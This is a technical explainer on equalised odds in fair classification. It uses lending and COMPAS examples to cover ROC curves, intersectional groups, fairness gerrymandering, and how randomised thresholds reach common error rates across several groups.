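# Randomised thresholds for equalised odds across several protected attributes and intersectional groups

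## Scores, thresholds and error rates by group

Equalised odds is a fairness criterion for yes-or-no decisions based on predictions, such as whether to grant a loan or release a defendant before trial. It requires that people with the same true outcome have the same chance of a positive decision whatever their group, where groups are defined by a protected attribute such as race or sex. A lender, for example, must approve borrowers who would repay at the same rate in every group, and likewise borrowers who would default. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the criterion under this name, along with a method for meeting it. The method leaves the predictive model unchanged and adjusts only each group's threshold, the score above which the decision is yes. One fixed threshold per group is rarely enough when there are three or more groups,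 so the method lets the threshold vary at random from one decision to the next.

### Two error rates and a curve

A hypothetical lender has records on 1,000 people, of whom 800 repaid their loans and 200 defaulted. Each person has a score, and a higher score means repayment is more likely. The lender approves everyone whose score is at or above some threshold. Repayment is the positive outcome, and approval is the positive decision.

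| Score band | Repaid | Defaulted | TPR with the threshold at the bottom of the band | FPR with the same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 and above | 400 | 20 | 400/800 = 0.50 | 20/200 = 0.10 |
| 600 to 699 | 240 | 40 | 640/800 = 0.80 | 60/200 = 0.30 |
| 500 to 599 | 120 | 60 | 760/800 = 0.95 | 120/200 = 0.60 |
| Below 500 | 40 | 80 | 800/800 = 1.00 | 200/200 = 1.00 |

With the threshold at 600, the lender approves the top two bands, which contain 640 people who repay and 60 who default. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a positive outcome who receive a positive decision, here 640 out of 800, or 0.80. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with a negative outcome who receive a positive decision, here 60 out of 200, or 0.30.

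The FPR is the share of defaulters who were approved, which is easy to confuse with the share of approved borrowers who default. Here the FPR is 0.30, but 60 of the 700 approved borrowers default, which is about 9%.

"Positive" is also only a label, and a positive decision can help or harm the person it concerns. In lending, the positive decision is to grant a loan, so a false positive is a borrower who gets a loan and then defaults. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, gives higher scores to people with a higher estimated risk. The positive decision there is to mark someone as high risk, so a false positive is a person who is wrongly marked as high risk and commits no new offence.

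Lowering the threshold can only add approvals, so neither rate can fall. In the table, moving from 700 to 600 adds 240 repayers and 40 defaulters. The next step adds 120 repayers and 60 defaulters, and the last adds 40 and 80. With FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical, the points run from (0, 0), where the lender approves nobody, through (0.10, 0.50), (0.30, 0.80) and (0.60, 0.95) to (1, 1), where it approves everybody. This is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name that comes from signal processing. Finer score bands would give more points and a smoother line.

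A perfect model approves every repayer and no defaulter, which puts it in the top left corner, at (0, 1). Guessing gives points on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A lender who ignores the score and approves each applicant with probability 0.4 will approve about 40% of the repayers and 40% of the defaulters, which is the point (0.4, 0.4). Other probabilities give the other points on the line. A score unrelated to the outcome also gives points on this diagonal, whatever threshold the lender sets.

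Statisticians often summarise the curve by the area under it, the AUC. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The scores of the lender in the table have an AUC of about 0.81.

### Why groups have different curves

Suppose the 1,000 people above all belong to one group, and in a second group the same threshold of 600 lets through 70% of repayers and 40% of defaulters. The second group's point, (0.40, 0.70), lies below and to the right of the first group's, so the score is worse at separating repayers from defaulters in the second group.

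A lower curve does not show that a group defaults more. If every band in the table held twice as many defaulters, the overall default rate would rise from 20% to 33%, but every FPR and TPR would stay the same, because each rate is calculated only from people with the same outcome. Hardt and colleagues give the same warning about their case study, which used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and counted anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt as a defaulter. The curves for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers differed, and the score predicted best for the white majority.

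Later work on mortgages helps explain such gaps. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked credit reports for 50 million American consumers to property and demographic records. They found that the AUC of a widely used credit score was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Differences in the data explained more of this gap than the model's being fitted mostly to the majority. Training a separate model for each group or giving the smaller groups more weight barely narrowed the gap, while differences in the make-up of credit files, such as having few loans or a short credit history, accounted for roughly half of it. This limits what lenders can achieve by adjusting thresholds, because no choice of threshold can supply information that the score lacks.

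A score can also disadvantage a group without lowering its ROC curve. Bennett (2025), in *New research reveals widespread bias, inefficiency in credit scoring and mortgage lending*, reports that Zilong Liu and Hongyan Liang found women's credit scores to be 6 to 8 points below men's after controls for credit history, although women at a given score defaulted no more often than men. If the only fault were a uniform deduction of seven points, the women's ROC curve would stay the same, because the ranking among women would not change. Each point on the curve would correspond to a threshold seven points lower, so a lender could correct the deduction with a lower threshold for women. However, Liu and Liang also found that the scores predicted default slightly better for men across most types of loan, and a difference in predictive accuracy does change the curve.

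Hardt and colleagues call the groups' ROC curves *identical* when the same threshold puts every group at the same point, and *matching* when the curves coincide but the thresholds along them differ between groups.

### Equalised odds and its weaker relatives

Write Y = 1 for a person who repays and Y = 0 for one who defaults, D = 1 for an approval, and A for the person's group. A decision rule satisfies equalised odds if, for every pair of groups a and b,

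P(D = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = b, Y = 1)

P(D = 1 | A = a, Y = 0) = P(D = 1 | A = b, Y = 0)

The first line equalises the TPR across groups, and the second equalises the FPR. Equivalently, once we know whether someone will repay, their group gives no further information about whether they get the loan. The definition allows any number of groups. With K groups there are 2(K − 1) separate equations, which together require every group to be at the same point on the ROC plot.

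A lender who uses one threshold for everyone will usually not achieve equalised odds. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit bureau records to census and tax data for over 25 million people. Among those who then went four years without a serious delinquency (a payment 90 or more days late), Black individuals had started with credit scores 71 points lower on average than white individuals. A shared threshold in the middle of the score range will therefore tend to reject a larger share of the Black borrowers who would have kept up their payments than of the white borrowers who would have done so.

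Equal opportunity requires only the first of the two equations. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, but the chance for people who would default may differ between groups. This is easier to satisfy because one fixed threshold per group is enough to match a single rate.

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups, regardless of the true outcome. Suppose a lender's decisions have an FPR of 0.30 and a TPR of 0.80 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, so that equalised odds holds. In the first group 800 people repay, and the lender approves 640 repayers and 60 defaulters, a total of 700. In the second group 500 people repay, and the lender approves 400 repayers and 150 defaulters, a total of 550. Approval rates of 70% and 55% violate demographic parity, even though the lender approves repayers at the same rate in both groups, and does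 the same for defaulters.

The general relation is short enough to write down. If p is the share of a group that repays,

approval rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

If two groups have the same FPR and TPR but different p, their approval rates can be equal only if TPR = FPR. Such a point lies on the diagonal of the ROC plot, where the lender's decisions are no better than random guessing. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also uses the ROC plot, where fixing an approval rate restricts each group to a straight line whose slope depends on p.

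Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds largely because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity. Demographic parity rules out perfect prediction whenever groups repay at different rates, since a lender who approved exactly the people who will repay would approve a larger share of one group than another. It also allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and haphazardly in another, as long as the approval percentages match. Equalised odds always allows the perfect predictor, and it rules out the haphazard lender, whose error rates would differ between the two groups.

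Equalised odds generally conflicts with another common requirement, calibration within groups, under which a given score must correspond to the same chance of repayment in every group. Bakker and colleagues note that when repayment rates differ between groups, only a score that predicts repayment perfectly can satisfy both requirements. Scholars also dispute whether decision-makers should equalise error rates at all.

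### Crossing several attributes

So far A has stood for one attribute, but people have a race and a sex and an age all at once. An intersectional group consists of the people who share one value of each of several protected attributes, such as Black women. Formally, the set of groups is the Cartesian product of the attributes, every combination of one value from each. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, build such a set from the COMPAS data by crossing two sexes with two races, which gives four groups. (Intersectionality in social theory is a richer idea, concerned with forms of disadvantage peculiar to people in several groups at once. Here the word refers only to the way of dividing people up.)

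Checking each attribute separately can miss disparities between intersectional groups. A lender might approve 90% of repaying Black men, 70% of repaying Black women, 70% of repaying white men and 90% of repaying white women. If the four groups contain equal numbers of repayers, the TPR is 80% for Black people, white people, men and women. The lender would pass an audit by race and an audit by sex, even though a creditworthy Black woman is three times as likely to be refused as a creditworthy white woman.

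The finer division increases the number of groups. The documentation of Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for assessing and reducing unfairness in models, includes an example that uses hospital data with six race categories. Crossing these with two sexes would give 12 groups and, by the formula above, 22 equations. Adding four age bands would give 48 groups and 94 equations. Many of those groups would be small, and each group's TPR is calculated only from its members with a positive outcome. In a group of 300 where one in ten has a positive outcome, that is 30 people.

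*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which deals with sparse intersectional groups of this kind, uses a slightly different form of the criterion. It compares each group with everyone outside it, whereas the definition above compares groups in pairs. The two forms agree when all the differences are zero, because each group's rate then equals the overall rate. Otherwise, the two forms can give gaps of different sizes.

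### Changing the decisions and leaving the model alone

If a model's decisions violate a fairness criterion, developers can alter the training data, build the criterion into training, or keep the trained model but change how its scores become decisions. The third approach is called post-processing, and it includes all the threshold methods in this report.

To set thresholds by post-processing, the lender needs a sample of people whose score, true outcome and group it knows. It does not need access to the model's inputs or inner workings, which is convenient in credit and criminal justice, where the scoring formula is often a trade secret. Hardt and colleagues point out that the thresholds can be calculated without individual records, using only the number of repayers and defaulters in each group and the distribution of scores among them. Once the thresholds are set, the lender needs only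 an applicant's score and group to make a decision.

Applying group thresholds requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision. Fairlearn's post-processing tool, for example, will not make a prediction without each person's protected attribute. A lender who has no record of applicants' race, or is not allowed to use it, cannot apply thresholds based on race.

The TPR and FPR should count all applicants, but a lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson addressed this problem for mortgage applicants in two ways. They looked at whether rejected applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans, after checking that such defaults closely track mortgage defaults among approved applicants. They also estimated the default risk of applicants at the margin of approval, using the fact that banks lend more freely just before regulators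 examine their record in local communities. Few lenders do this much, and error rates computed from approved borrowers alone cover only people who passed the lender's old threshold.

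## Why one threshold per group fails with three or more groups

A lender who gives each of K groups one fixed threshold has K thresholds to choose. Equalised odds requires them to satisfy 2(K − 1) equations, so the equations outnumber the thresholds when there are three or more groups.

| Groups | Thresholds to choose | Equations for equalised odds | Equations for equal opportunity or demographic parity |
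|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 12 | 12 | 22 | 11 |
| 40 | 40 | 78 | 39 |

With two groups, there are as many equations as unknowns, so any solutions are typically isolated points where the ROC curves cross. With three or more groups, the equations outnumber the unknowns, and typically the only solutions are to accept everyone or reject everyone, which puts all groups at (1, 1) or (0, 0) respectively, whatever their scores.

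On the ROC plot, the difficulty is that a third curve has to pass through exactly the point where the other two cross. Here are three invented curves:

| FPR | TPR, group 1 | TPR, group 2 | TPR, group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The ROC curves of groups 1 and 2 cross at (0.20, 0.60), those of groups 1 and 3 at (0.30, 0.68), and those of groups 2 and 3 near (0.37, 0.77). Fixed thresholds can therefore satisfy equalised odds for any two of these groups, but not for all three. For example, if the lender puts groups 1 and 2 at (0.20, 0.60), group 3 has a TPR of only 0.52 at the same FPR.

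Counting equations is a rule of thumb, not a proof, because three curves could meet at one point by coincidence, though a slight change in any of them would usually separate them again. Small and colleagues call a shared crossing "highly unlikely" with more than two groups. In the credit data that Hardt and colleagues studied, with four racial groups, no set of fixed thresholds satisfied equalised odds, so they had to randomise. Allowing small differences between groups does not always help. Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, point out that if the permitted differences are small enough, the only fixed thresholds left may be those that accept everyone or reject everyone.

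Equal opportunity and demographic parity are much easier to meet, because each imposes only K − 1 equations and leaves the lender one free choice. For equal opportunity, the lender can pick a target TPR, such as 0.80, and set each group's threshold so that 80% of its repayers qualify. For demographic parity, it does the same with the approval rate. This works for any number of groups as long as the rate changes smoothly with the threshold. If scores have only a few possible values, the groups' rates may not match exactly. The lender with four score bands can choose a TPR of 0.50, 0.80 or 0.95 but nothing in between, while the TPRs available for another group might be only 0.45, 0.78 and 0.93.

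### Fixed rules with more than one cut-off

The count assumes one threshold per group, but a lender could use several. Suppose the lender with four score bands approves people who score 700 or above and people in the 500s, but rejects those in the 600s. It then approves 520 of 800 repayers and 80 of 200 defaulters, which puts it at the point (0.40, 0.65). That point is well below the group's ROC curve, and the lender reaches it without randomness. With enough cut-offs and a fine enough score, a lender could bring several groups to one point this way. However, it would reject people who score 650 while lending to people who score 550, which few lenders could defend to their customers.

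Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, examined fixed rules of every kind, including those that use all of an applicant's features and no threshold. Such a rule satisfies equalised odds only if the feature values it accepts cover the same share of repayers in every group and the same share of defaulters in every group. This condition nearly restates the criterion, but a developer who picks the accepted values to predict repayment well has no reason to expect it to hold. Tang and Zhang also prove that, under mild assumptions, a randomised rule can satisfy equalised odds while still making some use of the features.

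### Curves that match and curves that never touch

The count is also misleading when the groups' ROC curves coincide, even if the groups reach the same point on the curve at different thresholds. Giving every group the same FPR then also gives them the same TPR. Half of the equations are therefore redundant, leaving only K − 1 equations for K thresholds, as under equal opportunity.

If one group's scores are uniformly reduced, as in the earlier example of women's credit scores, but the score is otherwise equally accurate in both groups, their curves match. Hardt and colleagues construct such a case and note that when the curves match, the best rule under equalised odds needs no randomness, however the two kinds of error are weighted.

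Real scores are unlikely to have identical ROC curves across groups, since identical curves must have the same area under them (AUC). Blattner and Nelson found a lower AUC for minority or low-income mortgage applicants, so the curves for that score and those groups cannot be identical. Equal AUCs would not guarantee identical curves, because two curves that cross can have the same area under them.

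If the score predicts better for one group at every level of strictness, that group's ROC curve lies above the other group's everywhere between its endpoints. For example, one group's TPR might be the FPR raised to the power 0.3, and another's the FPR raised to the power 0.5. At an FPR of 0.25, the TPRs are 0.66 and 0.50. The curves meet only where the FPR is 0 or 1, so even with two groups, fixed thresholds can satisfy equalised odds only by rejecting everyone or accepting everyone.

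### Is a crossing the best point for two groups?

Small and colleagues write that with two groups, a lender can achieve optimal equalised odds with one threshold per group, set where the curves cross. If the curves cross more than once, they recommend the crossing closest to (0, 1), the point of perfect prediction. This is right only if the lender must use fixed thresholds rather than randomised ones. Hardt and colleagues had already warned that a crossing might be a poor trade-off between the two kinds of error.

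Suppose the curves of two groups run in straight lines through these points, starting at (0, 0) and ending at (1, 1):

| FPR | TPR, group 1 | TPR, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The only crossing is at (0.05, 0.20), where the lender turns away four out of five people who would repay. A randomised threshold can put a group at points below its own curve, so the lender could use a fixed threshold to put group 2 at (0.30, 0.70) and a randomised one to bring group 1 down to the same point. In a group with 800 repayers and 200 defaulters, the lender would approve 160 repayers and 10 defaulters at the crossing, and 560 repayers and 60 defaulters at (0.30, 0.70). The lender would prefer the crossing only if one default cost more than eight repaid loans earned. The point (0.30, 0.70) is also better by the measure Small and colleagues use,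 distance from (0, 1), which is 0.42 there and 0.80 at the crossing.

A crossing can still be the best choice. The lower of the two curves bends there, with its slope falling from 4 to 2 in this example, and such a bend is optimal for a range of costs, here 8 to 16 repaid loans per default.

### How quickly groups multiply

Two sexes, five races and four age bands make 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 intersectional groups. With q yes-or-no attributes there are 2^q groups, which is 32 for five attributes and 1,024 for ten. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives the example of a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation. It reports over a thousand groups, and multiplying the options gives 2,520.

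There has to be a limit on how finely people are divided into groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) observes that if every conceivable subgroup counted, any imperfect model would be unfair to the group of people it got wrong. The paper therefore considers only groups that can be described in terms of protected attributes. This rules out such groups, but it leaves open which attributes to include and how finely to divide age or income.

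A computer can check 40 groups one by one. Kearns and colleagues prove that when there are too many groups to list, deciding whether any group suffers a violation is as hard as a learning problem that is computationally intractable in the worst case, although standard machine-learning methods often work in practice. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) handle large numbers of groups by searching for the worst-treated group, adding a limit on its disparity, retraining the model and searching again. Often, explicitly limiting fewer than ten groups was enough to bring all the others within the limit. Their method changes the model and tolerates small disparities, so it does not show that fixed thresholds can satisfy exact equalised odds.

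### From intersections to single attributes

A lender that achieves exact equalised odds across all 40 groups does not need to check sex, race and age separately. Women in this example belong to 20 of the groups, one for each combination of race and age band. Their overall TPR is a weighted average:

TPR for women = w₁ × TPR₁ + w₂ × TPR₂ + … + w₂₀ × TPR₂₀

Each weight is the share of all repaying women who belong to that group, so the weights add up to 1. If every group's TPR is 0.80, the average is 0.80 whatever the weights. The same is true for men, for each race, for each age band, and for pairs of attributes, such as race and sex across all ages. The same argument applies to the FPR, with weights that are shares of defaulters. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, state the corresponding result for demographic parity.

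The result still partly holds when the lender tolerates small differences. An average lies between the lowest and highest rates in it, so if no two of the 40 groups have rates that differ by more than 5 percentage points, neither do women and men. Morina and colleagues prove a similar result for limits on the ratio between two groups' rates.

Other ways of measuring disparity do not have this property. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so that tiny groups do not dominate. Suppose the 40 groups are of equal size, and the approval rate is 10 points below average in every group of women and 10 points above in every group of men. Each group then scores 0.025 × 0.10 = 0.0025, which is within a limit of 0.01. Women as a whole score 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, five times the limit. Kearns and colleagues can avoid this by also checking women as a whole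 and men as a whole.

Leaving out small intersectional groups causes a similar problem, since the people in them still count towards the totals for women or for a race. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, check only intersectional groups with enough data, so they add a separate requirement for each attribute. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026), which is about clustering people rather than making yes-or-no decisions about them, likewise limits the larger of the intersectional and single-attribute gaps.

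### Fairness gerrymandering

The converse is false. The earlier example of a lender that passed audits by race and by sex used only the TPR and equal numbers of repayers, but the converse also fails without these simplifications. In the invented figures below, both error rates pass and the groups differ in size.

| Group | Repayers approved | TPR | Defaulters approved | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
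| Black women | 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 5 of 50 | 0.10 |
| Black men | 180 of 200 | 0.90 | 25 of 50 | 0.50 |
| White women | 340 of 400 | 0.85 | 40 of 100 | 0.40 |
| White men | 300 of 400 | 0.75 | 20 of 100 | 0.20 |
| All Black people | 240 of 300 | 0.80 | 30 of 100 | 0.30 |
| All white people | 640 of 800 | 0.80 | 60 of 200 | 0.30 |
| All women | 400 of 500 | 0.80 | 45 of 150 | 0.30 |
| All men | 480 of 600 | 0.80 | 45 of 150 | 0.30 |

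The lender satisfies equalised odds exactly by race and by sex, yet it refuses 40% of creditworthy Black women and 10% of creditworthy Black men. Black women have the fewest repayers and the TPR furthest from 0.80. In a two-by-two table, the average TPRs are equal by race and by sex only if the size of each group's deviation from 0.80 is inversely proportional to its number of repayers. The smallest group can therefore be treated much worse than the rest while those averages stay equal.

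The score may also be no worse for Black women than for the other groups. All four points could lie on a single ROC curve, in which case the disparity exists only because the lender set the strictest threshold for Black women, and four better-chosen fixed thresholds would remove it.

Kearns and colleagues named this pattern fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party. In their example, race and sex are independent and evenly split, and a model gives a positive decision to all Black men and white women but to no Black women or white men. Half of each race and half of each sex therefore receive a positive decision. If the true outcome is unrelated to race and sex, the model also satisfies equal opportunity for each attribute separately.

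Fairness gerrymandering can happen without anyone intending it. Checking sex, race and age separately in the 40-group case takes only 16 equations, 2 × (1 + 4 + 3), compared with 78 for the intersections. A lender with 40 fixed thresholds therefore has 24 more thresholds than equations. This does not guarantee a solution, but if one exists there will usually be many, and the 16 equations give the lender no reason to choose one that treats the intersections alike.

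Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises later experiments in which common fairness methods, including post-processing, often met their targets for single attributes but left substantial disparities between intersectional groups. Coarse categories can also hide disparities. Lee and colleagues equalised predictions in the COMPAS data only between Caucasian and non-Caucasian defendants. This narrowed the gap between those two categories, but differences remained between men and women and among the ethnic groups within the non-Caucasian category.

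## How mixing thresholds reaches points below a group's ROC curve

Suppose the lender with four score bands draws a threshold at random for each applicant, 700 with probability 0.6 and 500 with probability 0.4. A threshold of 700 alone puts the group at (0.10, 0.50), and a threshold of 500 alone puts it at (0.60, 0.95). The draw is independent of the applicant, so 60% of repayers face 700, where half of them qualify, and 40% face 500, where 95% qualify. The TPR is therefore 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.68, and the FPR is likewise 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.30.

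In general, if the lender uses threshold s with probability w and threshold t otherwise,

TPR = w × TPR(s) + (1 − w) × TPR(t)

FPR = w × FPR(s) + (1 − w) × FPR(t)

As w goes from 0 to 1, the group's FPR and TPR move along the straight line between two points of its ROC curve. The curve bulges upwards, so the line runs below it. At an FPR of 0.30, this lender's curve has a TPR of 0.80, and the mixture has a TPR of 0.68.

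The lender can also mix more than two thresholds, including one so high that nobody qualifies and one so low that everybody does. The possible results for a group are all the weighted averages of points on its ROC curve. This set is called the curve's convex hull, and it is the group's attainable region. For this lender it is a polygon with corners at (0, 0), (0.10, 0.50), (0.30, 0.80), (0.60, 0.95) and (1, 1), and its lower edge is the diagonal.

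### From a mixture to a decision rule

The lender can get the same rates without drawing a threshold. People who score 700 or more pass both thresholds, people below 500 fail both, and people in between pass only when the draw gives 500. So the lender can approve everyone at 700 or above, reject everyone below 500, and approve people in between with probability p = 0.4. The middle two bands contain 360 repayers and 100 defaulters, so on average the lender approves 400 + 144 = 544 of the 800 repayers and 20 + 40 = 60 of the 200 defaulters, which again gives rates of 0.68 and 0.30.

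Working backwards from a target gives the probability:

p = (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.4

The same calculation with the TPRs, (0.68 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), also gives 0.4. If the two results differed, the target would not lie on the line between the two thresholds' ROC points, and the lender would have to try other thresholds.

The threshold needs to be drawn separately for each applicant. A lender who drew one threshold each morning and used it all day would put the group at (0.10, 0.50) on some days and (0.60, 0.95) on others, reaching (0.30, 0.68) only on average over many days.

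Moving a group below its curve allows three or more groups to reach the same point. In the earlier example of three curves, the curves for groups 1 and 3 cross at (0.30, 0.68), while group 2's curve has a TPR of 0.72 at the same FPR. The lender can keep fixed thresholds for groups 1 and 3 and use a randomised one to lower group 2's TPR to 0.68.

Mixing thresholds can equalise odds across any finite number of groups and still beat guessing, provided that each group's ROC curve rises above the diagonal somewhere. Each group's attainable region then contains a triangle whose base is the diagonal and whose tip lies above it. These triangles all overlap just above the middle of the diagonal, so every group can reach a common point that beats guessing, though perhaps not by much.

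### Why the region has a ceiling

No other use of the same scores can reach a TPR above 0.80 at an FPR of 0.30. At that FPR, the lender can approve 60 of the 200 defaulters. The top band has 20 repayers for every defaulter, the 600s have 6, the 500s have 2 and the bottom band has 0.5. A threshold of 600 approves everyone in the two best bands, which together contain 60 defaulters. Any other rule with the same FPR must replace some of these people with people from lower bands, where there are fewer repayers per defaulter. A lottery cannot help, because approving a fraction of a band adds repayers and defaulters in the same ratio as approving all of it. This is a case of the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

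The argument assumes that a higher band always has a better ratio of repayers to defaulters. Suppose the 600s held 120 repayers and 60 defaulters, and the 500s held 240 and 40. A threshold of 600 would put the group at (0.40, 0.65), in a dent in the curve. The lender could reach (0.40, 0.77), which is above the curve, by mixing thresholds of 700 and 500. It could reach (0.30, 0.80) by approving the top band and the 500s but rejecting the 600s. That point is above the hull as well, since mixtures of thresholds reach only 0.68 at that FPR. *FROC* (Vummintala, Das and Gujar, 2024), a paper on bringing the whole ROC curves of two groups close together, states that post-processing cannot move a group above its ROC curve, but this is true only if the curve has no dents.

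Fairlearn optionally allows reversed thresholds, which give the positive decision to people below a cut-off. Its documentation advises users to investigate whenever one appears, because it means the scores do not rise with the outcome as they should.

Hardt and colleagues call a decision rule *derived* if it depends only on the score, the group and chance. Every rule in this section is derived. A lender who built a new model from the applicants' full records might do better, but Hardt and colleagues prove that this brings no improvement if the score is already the true probability of repayment given everything in the record, including the group.

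The proof starts with any rule that uses the full record. For each applicant, the lender picks a random person from the same group with the same score and applies the rule to that person's record instead. Everyone in that group with that score is equally likely to repay, so the substitution changes neither error rate. The new rule needs only the score and the group, so it is a derived rule. Real scores fall short of this ideal, so their ceiling depends on the model as well as on how predictable repayment is.

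### Two thresholds or three

According to Hardt and colleagues, a mixture of two thresholds can reach any point between a group's ROC curve and the diagonal. This is correct if the curve is continuous, because any such point lies on a straight line that meets the curve on both sides of the point, and the two meeting points give the thresholds.

With only a few score values, there may be no suitable pair. The lender with four bands has five options: thresholds of 700, 600 and 500, accepting everyone and rejecting everyone. At an FPR of 0.30, mixtures of two of these options give TPRs of 0.30, 0.48, 0.61, 0.68 and 0.80, and nothing else. To reach (0.30, 0.70), the lender has to mix three. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of thresholds 700, 600 and 500:

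a + b + c = 1

0.10a + 0.30b + 0.60c = 0.30

0.50a + 0.80b + 0.95c = 0.70

The solution is a = 1/2, b = 1/6 and c = 1/3. People in the 600s pass if the draw gives 600 or 500, so their chance is 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. People in the 500s pass only if it gives 500, so their chance is 1/3. On average the lender approves 400 + 120 + 40 = 560 repayers and 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 defaulters, as intended.

Mixing at most three thresholds is enough to reach any point in the convex hull of a group's ROC curve. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set of points in the plane is a weighted average of at most three of them. The three thresholds may have to include one that accepts everyone or one that rejects everyone.

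With a finer score, two thresholds would be enough again. If the ratio of repayers to defaulters is the same throughout the 600s and people are spread evenly across the band, a threshold of 675 puts the group at (0.15, 0.575). Using 675 with probability 2/3 and 500 with probability 1/3 then gives exactly (0.30, 0.70). A lender without a finer score could split the 600s by giving each person in the band a random number as a tie-breaker, but that only moves randomness from the choice of threshold to the tie-breaker.

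### Starting from yes-or-no decisions

Some models give only a yes or a no, without a score. Hardt and colleagues handle this case with two probabilities for each group. A person whom the model would approve gets a loan with probability p₁, and a person whom it would reject gets one with probability p₀. The group's new rates, marked with an asterisk, are

TPR* = p₁ × TPR + p₀ × (1 − TPR)

FPR* = p₁ × FPR + p₀ × (1 − FPR)

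Setting p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 0 keeps every decision, while setting p₁ = 0 and p₀ = 1 reverses every decision. Setting both to 1 approves everyone, and setting both to 0 approves no one. These four settings give the corners of the region the lender can reach. For a model at (0.30, 0.80), the corners are, in the same order, (0.30, 0.80), (0.70, 0.20), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The half of this polygon below the diagonal is worse than guessing, so lenders have no use for it.

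The best rule is the solution of a linear program, a problem in which the quantity to minimise and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. For two groups, the four unknowns are the two probabilities in each group. The quantity to minimise is the expected loss from errors, which is a weighted sum of these probabilities. Equalised odds adds two equations, and each probability must lie between 0 and 1. Standard software solves such problems quickly.

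The same program works for K groups, with 2K unknowns and 2(K − 1) equations. That always leaves two degrees of freedom, which correspond to the two coordinates of the common point.

The region is smaller without a score. At an FPR of 0.10, the polygon around (0.30, 0.80) reaches a TPR of at most 0.27, whereas the lender with the four score bands can reach 0.50 by setting the threshold at 700.

### Different lotteries for the same point

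A lender with four score bands can set four approval probabilities but has only two error rates to match. Many rules can therefore reach the same point below the ROC curve, and they differ in which applicants receive a randomised decision.

Vummintala and colleagues mix a single threshold with accepting everyone and rejecting everyone. To reach (0.30, 0.70) this way, the lender uses a threshold of 600 with probability 0.80, accepts regardless of score with probability 0.06 and rejects regardless of score with probability 0.14. On average, it therefore ignores the score for 20% of applications and accepts 30% of those at random.

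Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, call this kind of mixture AntiDiagonal. (They plot the FPR against the share of repayers rejected, and on that plot the line of random guessing slopes downwards.) The lender starts from a base rule with rates FPR₀ and TPR₀. With probability λ it ignores the base rule and approves the applicant with probability p, so the new rates are

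TPR* = (1 − λ) × TPR₀ + λp

FPR* = (1 − λ) × FPR₀ + λp

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes p, because a score-blind lottery approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate. This gives

λ = 1 − (TPR* − FPR*) / (TPR₀ − FPR₀)

p = (FPR* − (1 − λ) × FPR₀) / λ

With the base rule at (0.30, 0.80) and the target at (0.30, 0.70), λ = 1 − 0.40/0.50 = 0.2 and p = (0.30 − 0.24)/0.2 = 0.3, the same lottery as before. If λ or p falls outside 0 to 1, the target cannot be reached from that base rule.

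Their alternative, LabelFlipping, works like the method for yes-or-no models. The lender applies the base rule, then reverses some approvals and some rejections. Here it would let 86% of approvals stand and turn 6% of rejections into approvals. AntiDiagonal gives the same chances of approval, since 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Jiang and Dobriban describe the two methods as mathematically equivalent. This is true for targets on and above the diagonal, but only label flipping can reach targets below it.

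The table gives each band's chance of approval under three rules, all of which put the group at (0.30, 0.70). Jiang and Dobriban's method, which searches for the rule that changes the fewest decisions, would select the one in the last column.

| Score band | Mixing thresholds 700, 600 and 500 | Threshold 600 with a score-blind lottery, or with label flipping | Fewest changes to the base rule |
|---|---|---|---|
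| 700 and above | 1 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 600 to 699 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| 500 to 599 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Below 500 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| People whose result depends on chance | 460 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 580 of 1,000 |

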